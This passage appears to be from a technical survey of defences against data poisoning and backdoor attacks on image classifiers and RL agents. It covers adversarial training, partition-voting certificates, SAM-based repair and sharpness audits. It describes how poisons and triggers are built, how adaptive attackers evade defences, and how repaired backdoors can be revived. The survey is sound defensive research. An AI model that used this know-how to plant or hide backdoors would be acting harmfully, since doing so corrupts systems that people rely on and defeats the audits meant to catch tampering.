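The model learns to classify the targets correctly despite poisons designed to prevent it. The victim has an advantage over a real attacker because it makes poisons for the exact model it is training and doesn't need a surrogate.

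Gradient matching's success rate fell from 90% to 0%, and MetaPoison's from 70% to 10%. With 20 trials, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. In the gradient-matching test, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes.

In these attacks, the attacker adapted to the defence where possible by training the surrogate with it. Geiping and colleagues also tried running the defence while making the poisons, but the extra randomness made the poisons hard to optimise, which weakened the attack. That is encouraging for the victim, though a better optimiser might overcome this difficulty.

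The defence also worked when the victim retrained only the last layer, but only when the victim poisoned three-quarters of each batch. The bullseye polytope attack, which always succeeded against an undefended model, succeeded 90% of the time when the victim poisoned a quarter of each batch, 70% with half, and 10% with three-quarters. Simple filters did better in this test, stopping the attack completely with almost no loss of accuracy, but Geiping and colleagues gave the filters an unrealistic advantage by supplying the exact number of poisons.

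Training against one kind of poison does not always protect against another. Geiping and colleagues tested two backdoor patches, a noisy checkerboard and a browser logo, on 5% of the training images. Training with random noise patches reduced the checkerboard's success rate from 70% to 30%, but the logo's only from 80% to 66%. Training with patches cut from other training images, which is the same as CutMix, reduced both to about 26%.

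### Friendly noise

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, looked for a cheaper way to disrupt poisons. A poison's perturbation is finely tuned, so further changes to its pixels can spoil its gradient. The victim would like to change every image as much as possible without changing what the model learns from it. After five epochs of training, the victim computes a fixed perturbation ε for each image x:

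ε = argmin of KL( f(x + ε) ‖ f(x) ) − λ‖ε‖

Here f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, and KL measures how far one such list is from another. The first term keeps the model's output the same, and the second rewards a large perturbation, up to 16/255 per pixel. The victim also adds new random noise to every image at each training step.

Liu and colleagues compared this with other defences on 20 sets of gradient-matching poisons, training each victim for 80 epochs:

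| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.5% | not given |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 60% | 92.0% | 2 h 37 min |
| DP-SGD | 5% | 75.7% | 38 min |
| Training on fresh poisons | 0% | 91.3% | 4 h 30 min |
| Friendly and random noise | 0% | 91.5% | 37 min |

Training on fresh poisons lowered accuracy by about two points here, compared with nearly four in the original 40-epoch test. Friendly noise protected the model just as well in about a seventh of the time.

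The optimised "friendly" perturbation may not be necessary. Random noise alone, drawn uniformly from ±32/255, also reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and left accuracy at 91.6%. The optimised perturbation did help when combined with two other kinds of random noise, which lowered accuracy by about four points when used alone.

The defence was weaker against other attacks. Sleeper Agent still succeeded on 22% of triggered images, down from 83%. When the victim retrained only the last layer, bullseye polytope succeeded 35% of the time, and accuracy fell from 92% to 79%.

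An adaptive attacker can average over a sample of noise patterns, as with random crops. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they argue that such an attacker would have to account for an impossible number of patterns, 2^p for an image with p pixels. They tested an attack of this kind by adding random noise while making Sleeper Agent's poisons, and its success against the defence rose from 22% to 31%. They treat this as no real change because each figure has an error of eight or nine points, but a test this imprecise can't rule out a useful gain for the attacker.

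All of these experiments predate SAPA. SAPA does not optimise for noise in the poisons' pixels, so it might lose its advantage over gradient matching if the victim adds such noise.

### Adversarial training against unlearnable data

Ordinary adversarial training did little against gradient matching in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but it suits unlearnable data better. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proposes it as a defence against availability attacks. The victim minimises the average of

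max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ; x + Δ, y)

where L is the loss on one image x with label y, and r limits the change to any pixel. If the data owner has already added noise δ to the image, and δ is no larger than r, then Δ = −δ is one of the allowed changes and restores the clean image. Therefore

L(θ; x, y) ≤ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ; x + δ + Δ, y)

A model with a low worst-case loss on the noisy images must also have a low loss on the clean ones, which the victim has never seen.

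Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 in every clean image. The owner raises it to 108 in pictures of cats and lowers it to 92 in pictures of dogs, which gives the model a perfect shortcut. Adversarial training with r = 8 can move both values back to 100, so the pixel no longer reveals the label. With r = 4, the values can get no closer than 104 and 96, so the model can still use the pixel to tell cats from dogs.

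The limit r therefore has to be at least as large as the owner's noise, but large values reduce accuracy. When Geiping and colleagues tested adversarial training against bullseye polytope, accuracy was 92.0% without adversarial training, 77.8% with a limit of 8/255 and 59.0% with a limit of 16/255. In Liu and colleagues' table, adversarial training lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, which suggests a much smaller limit.

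He and colleagues' victim models reached 73.2% accuracy with adversarial training despite SAPA's noise, almost 22 points below a normal model trained on clean data. Judging by Geiping and colleagues' figures, adversarial training itself accounts for perhaps two-thirds of that gap. A company that used the images without permission would get a working but noticeably less accurate model.

The inequality doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss, and a data owner can try to keep that loss high by simulating adversarial training while making the noise. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) cites one such method, robust unlearnable examples.

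### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the number of models that each poison can reach:

1. Assign every training example to one of k groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train a separate model on each group, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of the data.
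3. Let all k models classify the test input, and output the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Adding or removing one training example changes one group, and therefore at most one model and one vote. In the worst case, the attacker takes that vote from the leading class and gives it to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the leading class c has n_c votes, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

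⌊ (n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + t)) / 2 ⌋

where t is 1 if class c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Suppose 50 models vote 30 to 14 for "frog" over "ship", with the other six votes spread among other classes. Eight changes to the training set can at most tie the vote at 22 to 22, so the prediction survives eight changes if "frog" wins ties and seven if "ship" does. A modified image counts as two changes, because its new pixel values can move it to another group, removing an example from one group and adding one to the other. The guarantee therefore covers four modified images if "frog" wins ties and three if "ship" does.

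This guarantee holds however the attacker made the poisons, even if the attacker knows every seed and setting. It already assumes that one poison gives complete control of a model, so better optimisation doesn't help the attacker. The victim must fix the seed so that the unaffected models come out exactly the same, although a fixed seed would help an attacker against an ordinary model.

The guarantee partly extends to backdoors. If the vote has a large enough lead on an image with the trigger, the poisons cannot change the prediction for that image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

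### How many poisons the guarantee covers

More models allow a larger lead, but each one has less data to learn from. The last column of Levine and Feizi's results gives the largest number of changes at which half of all test images are both correctly classified and certified:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
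| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On CIFAR-10, a guarantee against nine changes covers four modified images, or 0.008% of the training set, because each modified image counts as two changes. Gradient matching usually modifies 500 images, or 1,000 changes. Since a vote among k models can never certify more than k/2 changes, covering that attack would take at least 2,000 models, each trained on about 25 images. The vote was already wrong more than half the time with 50 images per model. Even the best CIFAR-10 guarantee lowers accuracy by over 20 points compared with an ordinary classifier. On MNIST, which is much easier to learn from small samples, the guarantee covers 254 modified images. That is 0.4% of the data,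 which is within the range of real attacks.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. The victim can then trust the images and use all of them, without labels, to train one shared feature extractor. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version certified against 392 label changes and was 89.0% accurate. But it does not protect against clean-label poisons, which alter the images and could corrupt the extractor that every model shares.

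These results suggest that the number of poisons a defence can tolerate depends on how little data a model needs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction takes at least n clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisons in a training set of N. If this is true, partition voting is already optimal up to a constant factor, provided its models learn as efficiently as possible. Better guarantees would have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

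### Later guarantees

Some gains are still possible within that constant factor. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, assigned by a fixed pattern. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to graphs, where examples depend on one another, by placing every edge and label in exactly one group.

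Levine and Feizi's assumption that one poisoned example controls a whole model is usually too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many label changes each model can withstand, then find the fewest that would overturn the vote. In the 30-to-14 example, with ties going to the leader, an attacker must switch nine models. If switching each model takes three label changes, the attacker needs 27, so the vote is safe against 26 instead of eight. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, ten models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more label changes than 1,000 models certified under the old assumption. However, the exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks and covers only label changes.

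*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates bounds on what training could produce under any allowed change to the data, instead of training many models. For label changes on MNIST, this took seconds, whereas partition voting took about 20 hours. The bounds become loose when there are many classes, and the MNIST test first reduced each image to 32 numbers. Mohgaonkar and colleagues find that bounds of this type can become useless after a few training steps.

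DP-SGD can also provide a guarantee if the noise is strong enough. In its simplest form, differential privacy means that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at least e^(−ε) and at most e^ε. Suppose there are two classes, ε = 0.1, and a randomly trained model gives the correct class with probability 0.9. After five examples are changed, this probability is still at least 0.9 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.55, so a majority vote over many training runs stays correct. After six, this lower bound falls to 0.49 and no longer guarantees a correct majority. Hong and colleagues mostly used too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so their results are only empirical.

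*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter guarantees of this kind and combines them with noise on the test input. The method also works with partition voting. It can certify a prediction when the attacker both poisons the training data and slightly changes the test image, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the trigger being harmless on its own.

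A vote can also resist far more poisons than it can certify. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) reports tests with 15 models, which can certify at most seven changes. Targeted misclassification stayed below 1% until poisons made up more than 15% of the data, and reached 28% at 40%. Accuracy stayed around 80%. An attacker who designed the poisons to overturn the vote might do better, up to the limit set by the guarantee.

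## Flatness as a defence: training, repair and auditing

Unlike most defences that change the training, SAM usually makes a model more accurate, so its only drawback for a victim would be longer training. Tan and colleagues list other benefits that researchers have linked to SAM, including better tolerance of wrong labels and less leakage of information about the training data. A defender can train with SAM from the start, use it to repair a model that already has a backdoor, or measure sharpness to audit a finished model.

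### A flat training loss can protect a backdoor

SAM flattens the training loss, and if the training set contains poisons, that loss includes them. Take a backdoor attack that puts triggered images in the training set with the attacker's label, and let p be the poison rate. The training loss is

L = (1 − p) L_clean + p L_poison

Neither part can be negative. If the sharpness at the trained parameters is s, then the loss on the poisons is at most

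(L + s) / p

for every model within the radius ρ. With p = 0.05 and L = s = 0.01, the limit is 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.67 for the attacker's label. A victim who reduces s lowers this limit, so flatter training makes the backdoor more stable along with everything else the model has learned.

The bound doesn't cover gradient matching or Sleeper Agent. Their poisons contain neither the target nor the trigger, so the attacker's loss Q is not part of the training loss, and flattening the training loss does not necessarily change Q.

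### Victims that train with SAM

He et al. found that training the victim model with SAM instead of SGD gave no protection against targeted attacks. It lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks by about 12 points, to 80% for Sleeper Agent and 85% for Sleeper Agent with SAPA added.

Independent tests are less favourable to SAM. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, measured how much a trigger changes each neuron's activation. Training on poisoned data with SAM made the neurons that responded most to the trigger respond even more strongly, and sometimes made unrelated neurons respond less. The bound above applies to all ten attacks they tested, because each puts the trigger in the training images. It does not apply to Sleeper Agent, which may be why SAM weakened that attack.

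They use this effect to find poisons. The defender trains a throwaway model on the suspect data with SAM, and an existing detection method then looks for unusual features in it. On CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 5%, SAM raised the average share of poisons found by each of five detection methods by 3 to 86 percentage points. The largest gain was from 14% to 99%. But the defender needs 2,500 images known to be clean, and SAM can also increase false alarms. Against a simple patch attack, the share of clean images flagged by one method rose from 0.1% to 13.3%, or about 6,300 images, in a dataset with 2,500 poisons.

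In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions. The attacker tampers with the agent's recorded experience so that a trigger makes it take a chosen action. Of the seven techniques they compared for helping agents keep learning, only SAM made backdoors more effective. On robotic tasks, it raised the attack success rate from 0.178 to 0.326 when the attacker took a finished agent and trained it further. In that setting, the attacker runs the training and decides whether to use SAM. When the owner trained the agent from scratch, SAM left the attack's success virtually unchanged, so it did not protect the owner.

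### Repairing a model with clean data

SAM works much better as a defence when the data is clean. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), Zhu, Wei and colleagues assume that the victim has a backdoored model and a small set of clean images, usually 5% of the training set. Ordinary fine-tuning on these images hardly moves the parameters, because the model already fits the images well and the gradients are tiny. Against one attack, 100 epochs of fine-tuning lowered the success rate only from 98% to 82%.

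They noticed that the neurons most responsive to the trigger tend to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, therefore fine-tunes with a version of SAM that shifts large weights further. With g for the gradient of the loss on clean images and T for the diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, the shift is

v = ρ T²g / ‖Tg‖

Suppose two weights are 2 and 0.5, both gradient entries are 1, and ρ = 0.1. The shift is about (0.194, 0.012), so the larger weight moves 16 times as far. Ordinary SAM would move both by 0.071. The gradient at the shifted weights is much larger than in ordinary fine-tuning, especially for the neurons that carry the backdoor, and those neurons' weights shrink. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained on poisoned data with SAM, the weights of such neurons grew because the model was still learning from the poisons.

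The table gives averages over ten backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on TinyImageNet, with 10% of the training data poisoned.

| Model | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | TinyImageNet attack success | TinyImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 95.7% | 91.2% | 89.6% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.8% | 91.8% | 41.8% | 55.8% |
| FT-SAM | 2.5% | 92.1% | 1.2% | 52.2% |

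The average for ordinary fine-tuning combines backdoors that it nearly eliminated with others that still succeeded more than 80% of the time. After FT-SAM, no backdoor on either dataset succeeded more than 5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose only because two of the backdoored models had started below 85%. FT-SAM also worked with 500 clean images, or 1% of the training set, but accuracy was about two points lower. The ten attacks do not include Sleeper Agent or SAPA, and a targeted attack may not leave the same trace in the weights, because it has no trigger for particular neurons to respond to.

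### Repaired models can relearn the backdoor

A low attack success rate after repair doesn't mean the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) repaired models with FT-SAM and four other methods, then trained each one for five more epochs on 1,000 images. These included a few poisoned images, fewer than 1% of the number used in the original attack. All the repaired models quickly regained the backdoor, while models that had never had one did not learn it. For two of the strongest repair methods, the attack success rate recovered by an average of 82% and 85%.

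Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and correct labels kept the attack's success rate low even after the extra training. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but the comparison suggests why the other repairs fail. They examined the models on the straight line between the backdoored parameters and the repaired ones, and concluded that the usual methods do not move far enough from the backdoored model. Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the repaired model further away using gradients computed at a point between the two models. It needs a reconstruction of the trigger, and they report that it keeps the success rate low after retraining on poisons.

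This weakness matters most to a victim who repairs a model and then keeps fine-tuning it on data the attacker can access. But Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the repaired model, by training a small network to add faint perturbations to triggered images. Attackers can also use flatness, as in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024).

### Auditing a model by directional sharpness

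Ordinary sharpness is a weak test of whether a poisoned model sits at a sharper point of the training loss than a clean one, because it averages over the whole dataset and gradients from different examples can cancel. If half the examples have a gradient of 1 and the other half have a gradient of −1, the average is zero and the loss looks flat, even though each example's own loss is steep. The gradients cancel less completely in a small random batch. With per-example gradients of length 1, batches of 16 and a perturbation radius of ρ = 0.05, the typical sharpness on a batch is 0.05/√16 = 0.0125.

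Tan and colleagues therefore propose directional sharpness, which they measure as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of 16 training images, and record the loss L_t and the sharpness s_t on that batch.
2. Take one small SAM step on the same batch.
3. Repeat with new batches, ten times in all.
4. Compute the standard deviation of log(s_t² / L_t) over the ten steps.

The values should stay steady for a model in a wide flat region, but fluctuate for one in a narrow pocket as it drifts into sharper surroundings.

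The theory behind the method explains only part of this, so the case for this particular score is mainly empirical. Tan and colleagues prove that exponentially growing sharpness implies an unstable minimum, but they also prove that the expected value of s_t² always lies between two fixed multiples of the training loss. Dividing by the loss should therefore remove most of that growth. The final score also does not depend on how large the sharpness is. For example, ratios of 1, 2, 1, 2 and of 100, 200, 100, 200 give the same standard deviation.

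The experiments paired each poisoned model with a clean one of the same test accuracy. The table shows the poisoned model's score divided by the clean model's. Ordinary sharpness here is measured over the full dataset and adjusted for the scale of the weights.

| Poisoned model | Directional sharpness | Ordinary sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| SAPA backdoor, ResNet-18 | about 60 times | 4.6 times |
| Patch backdoor, VGG-16 | 16 times | 1.7 times |
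| Patch backdoor, ResNet-18 | 4 times | 1.03 times |

All three attacks poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, and SAPA had a perturbation budget of 16/255. SAPA was the easiest to detect, but it flattens the attacker's loss rather than the training loss and was not designed to evade this audit. An attacker who knew about the audit could add a surrogate's directional sharpness to the objective, and SAPA's result gives little evidence of how easy that attack would be to detect.

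Ma and colleagues found a related signal in reinforcement learning, where backdoor attacks widened the range of sharpness values during training by 635%.

An auditor still has to decide what counts as a high score. Tan and colleagues suggest collecting models of known quality for the same task, choosing a threshold that separates the good from the bad at an acceptable level of risk, and applying it only to that family of tasks. In their own results, two honestly trained VGG-16 models scored 5.7 with SGD and 1.1 with SAM. This fivefold difference, with no poison involved, is larger than the gap between the clean and backdoored ResNet-18 models with the patch. The reference models should therefore share the audited model's training recipe, and there should be several of them, since each comparison in the table uses only one pair of models.

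A high score doesn't identify the cause either, because wrong labels and overfitting also raise it. The published scores were computed on the clean training set, which a victim of poisoning does not have. The victim might still be able to verify enough clean images, since ten batches of 16 are only 160.

The audit takes less than half a second. A company can also prove the audit score cryptographically without revealing its data. For a VGG-11, this would take an estimated 89 minutes, compared with more than 13 years to prove the whole training run. But the proof assumes that the dataset is authentic, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some backdoors may be impossible to detect from the model and its training data.

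### Deferred poisoning: a different kind of curvature

*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the model working on ordinary images but makes it fragile. The attack has no trigger or target. The attacker perturbs the training images so that the trained model's loss curves sharply around each input, and small changes to an image can then cause errors.

The attacker alternates between training a surrogate on both the clean and the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations. The adjustment lowers the loss on the perturbed images while raising tr(HᵀH), where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the *pixels*, with the parameters fixed. Computing H takes about 8 seconds for CIFAR-10 images, so the attacker instead maximises ‖Hu‖² for a unit vector u, which takes 0.008 seconds.

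The poisons left ResNet-18's accuracy on TinyImageNet at 72%, but the smallest change that fooled the model, relative to the size of the image, fell from 0.28% to 0.09%. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 89% to 75%, a drop that an ordinary validation test would probably catch.

Training with SAM barely helped. For a poisoned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised the smallest successful change only from 0.39% to 0.41%, compared with 1.24% for a clean model. SAM flattens the loss with respect to the parameters, whereas this attack works on the inputs. The curvatures with respect to parameters and inputs can differ widely, even in a model that simply predicts y as wx. For the loss ½(wx − y)², the curvature is x² with respect to w and w² with respect to x. At w = 10, x = 1 and y = 10, the loss is zero, but the curvature is 1 for the weight and 100 for the input, so an audit that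 shifted only the weight would miss the sensitivity to the input.

Directional sharpness also shifts only the parameters, and nobody appears to have tried it on a model with deferred poisoning. A check that shifts only the inputs can miss a SAPA backdoor, which reduced the smallest successful change to a VGG-16's inputs only from 1.19% to 1.01%, whereas deferred poisoning reduced it to 0.32%. An audit for both attacks would need to test the parameters and the inputs separately. Even random noise in the inputs can reveal poisoning. With Gaussian noise added to the CIFAR-10 test images, the clean VGG-16 was still 80% accurate and the poisoned one only 45%.
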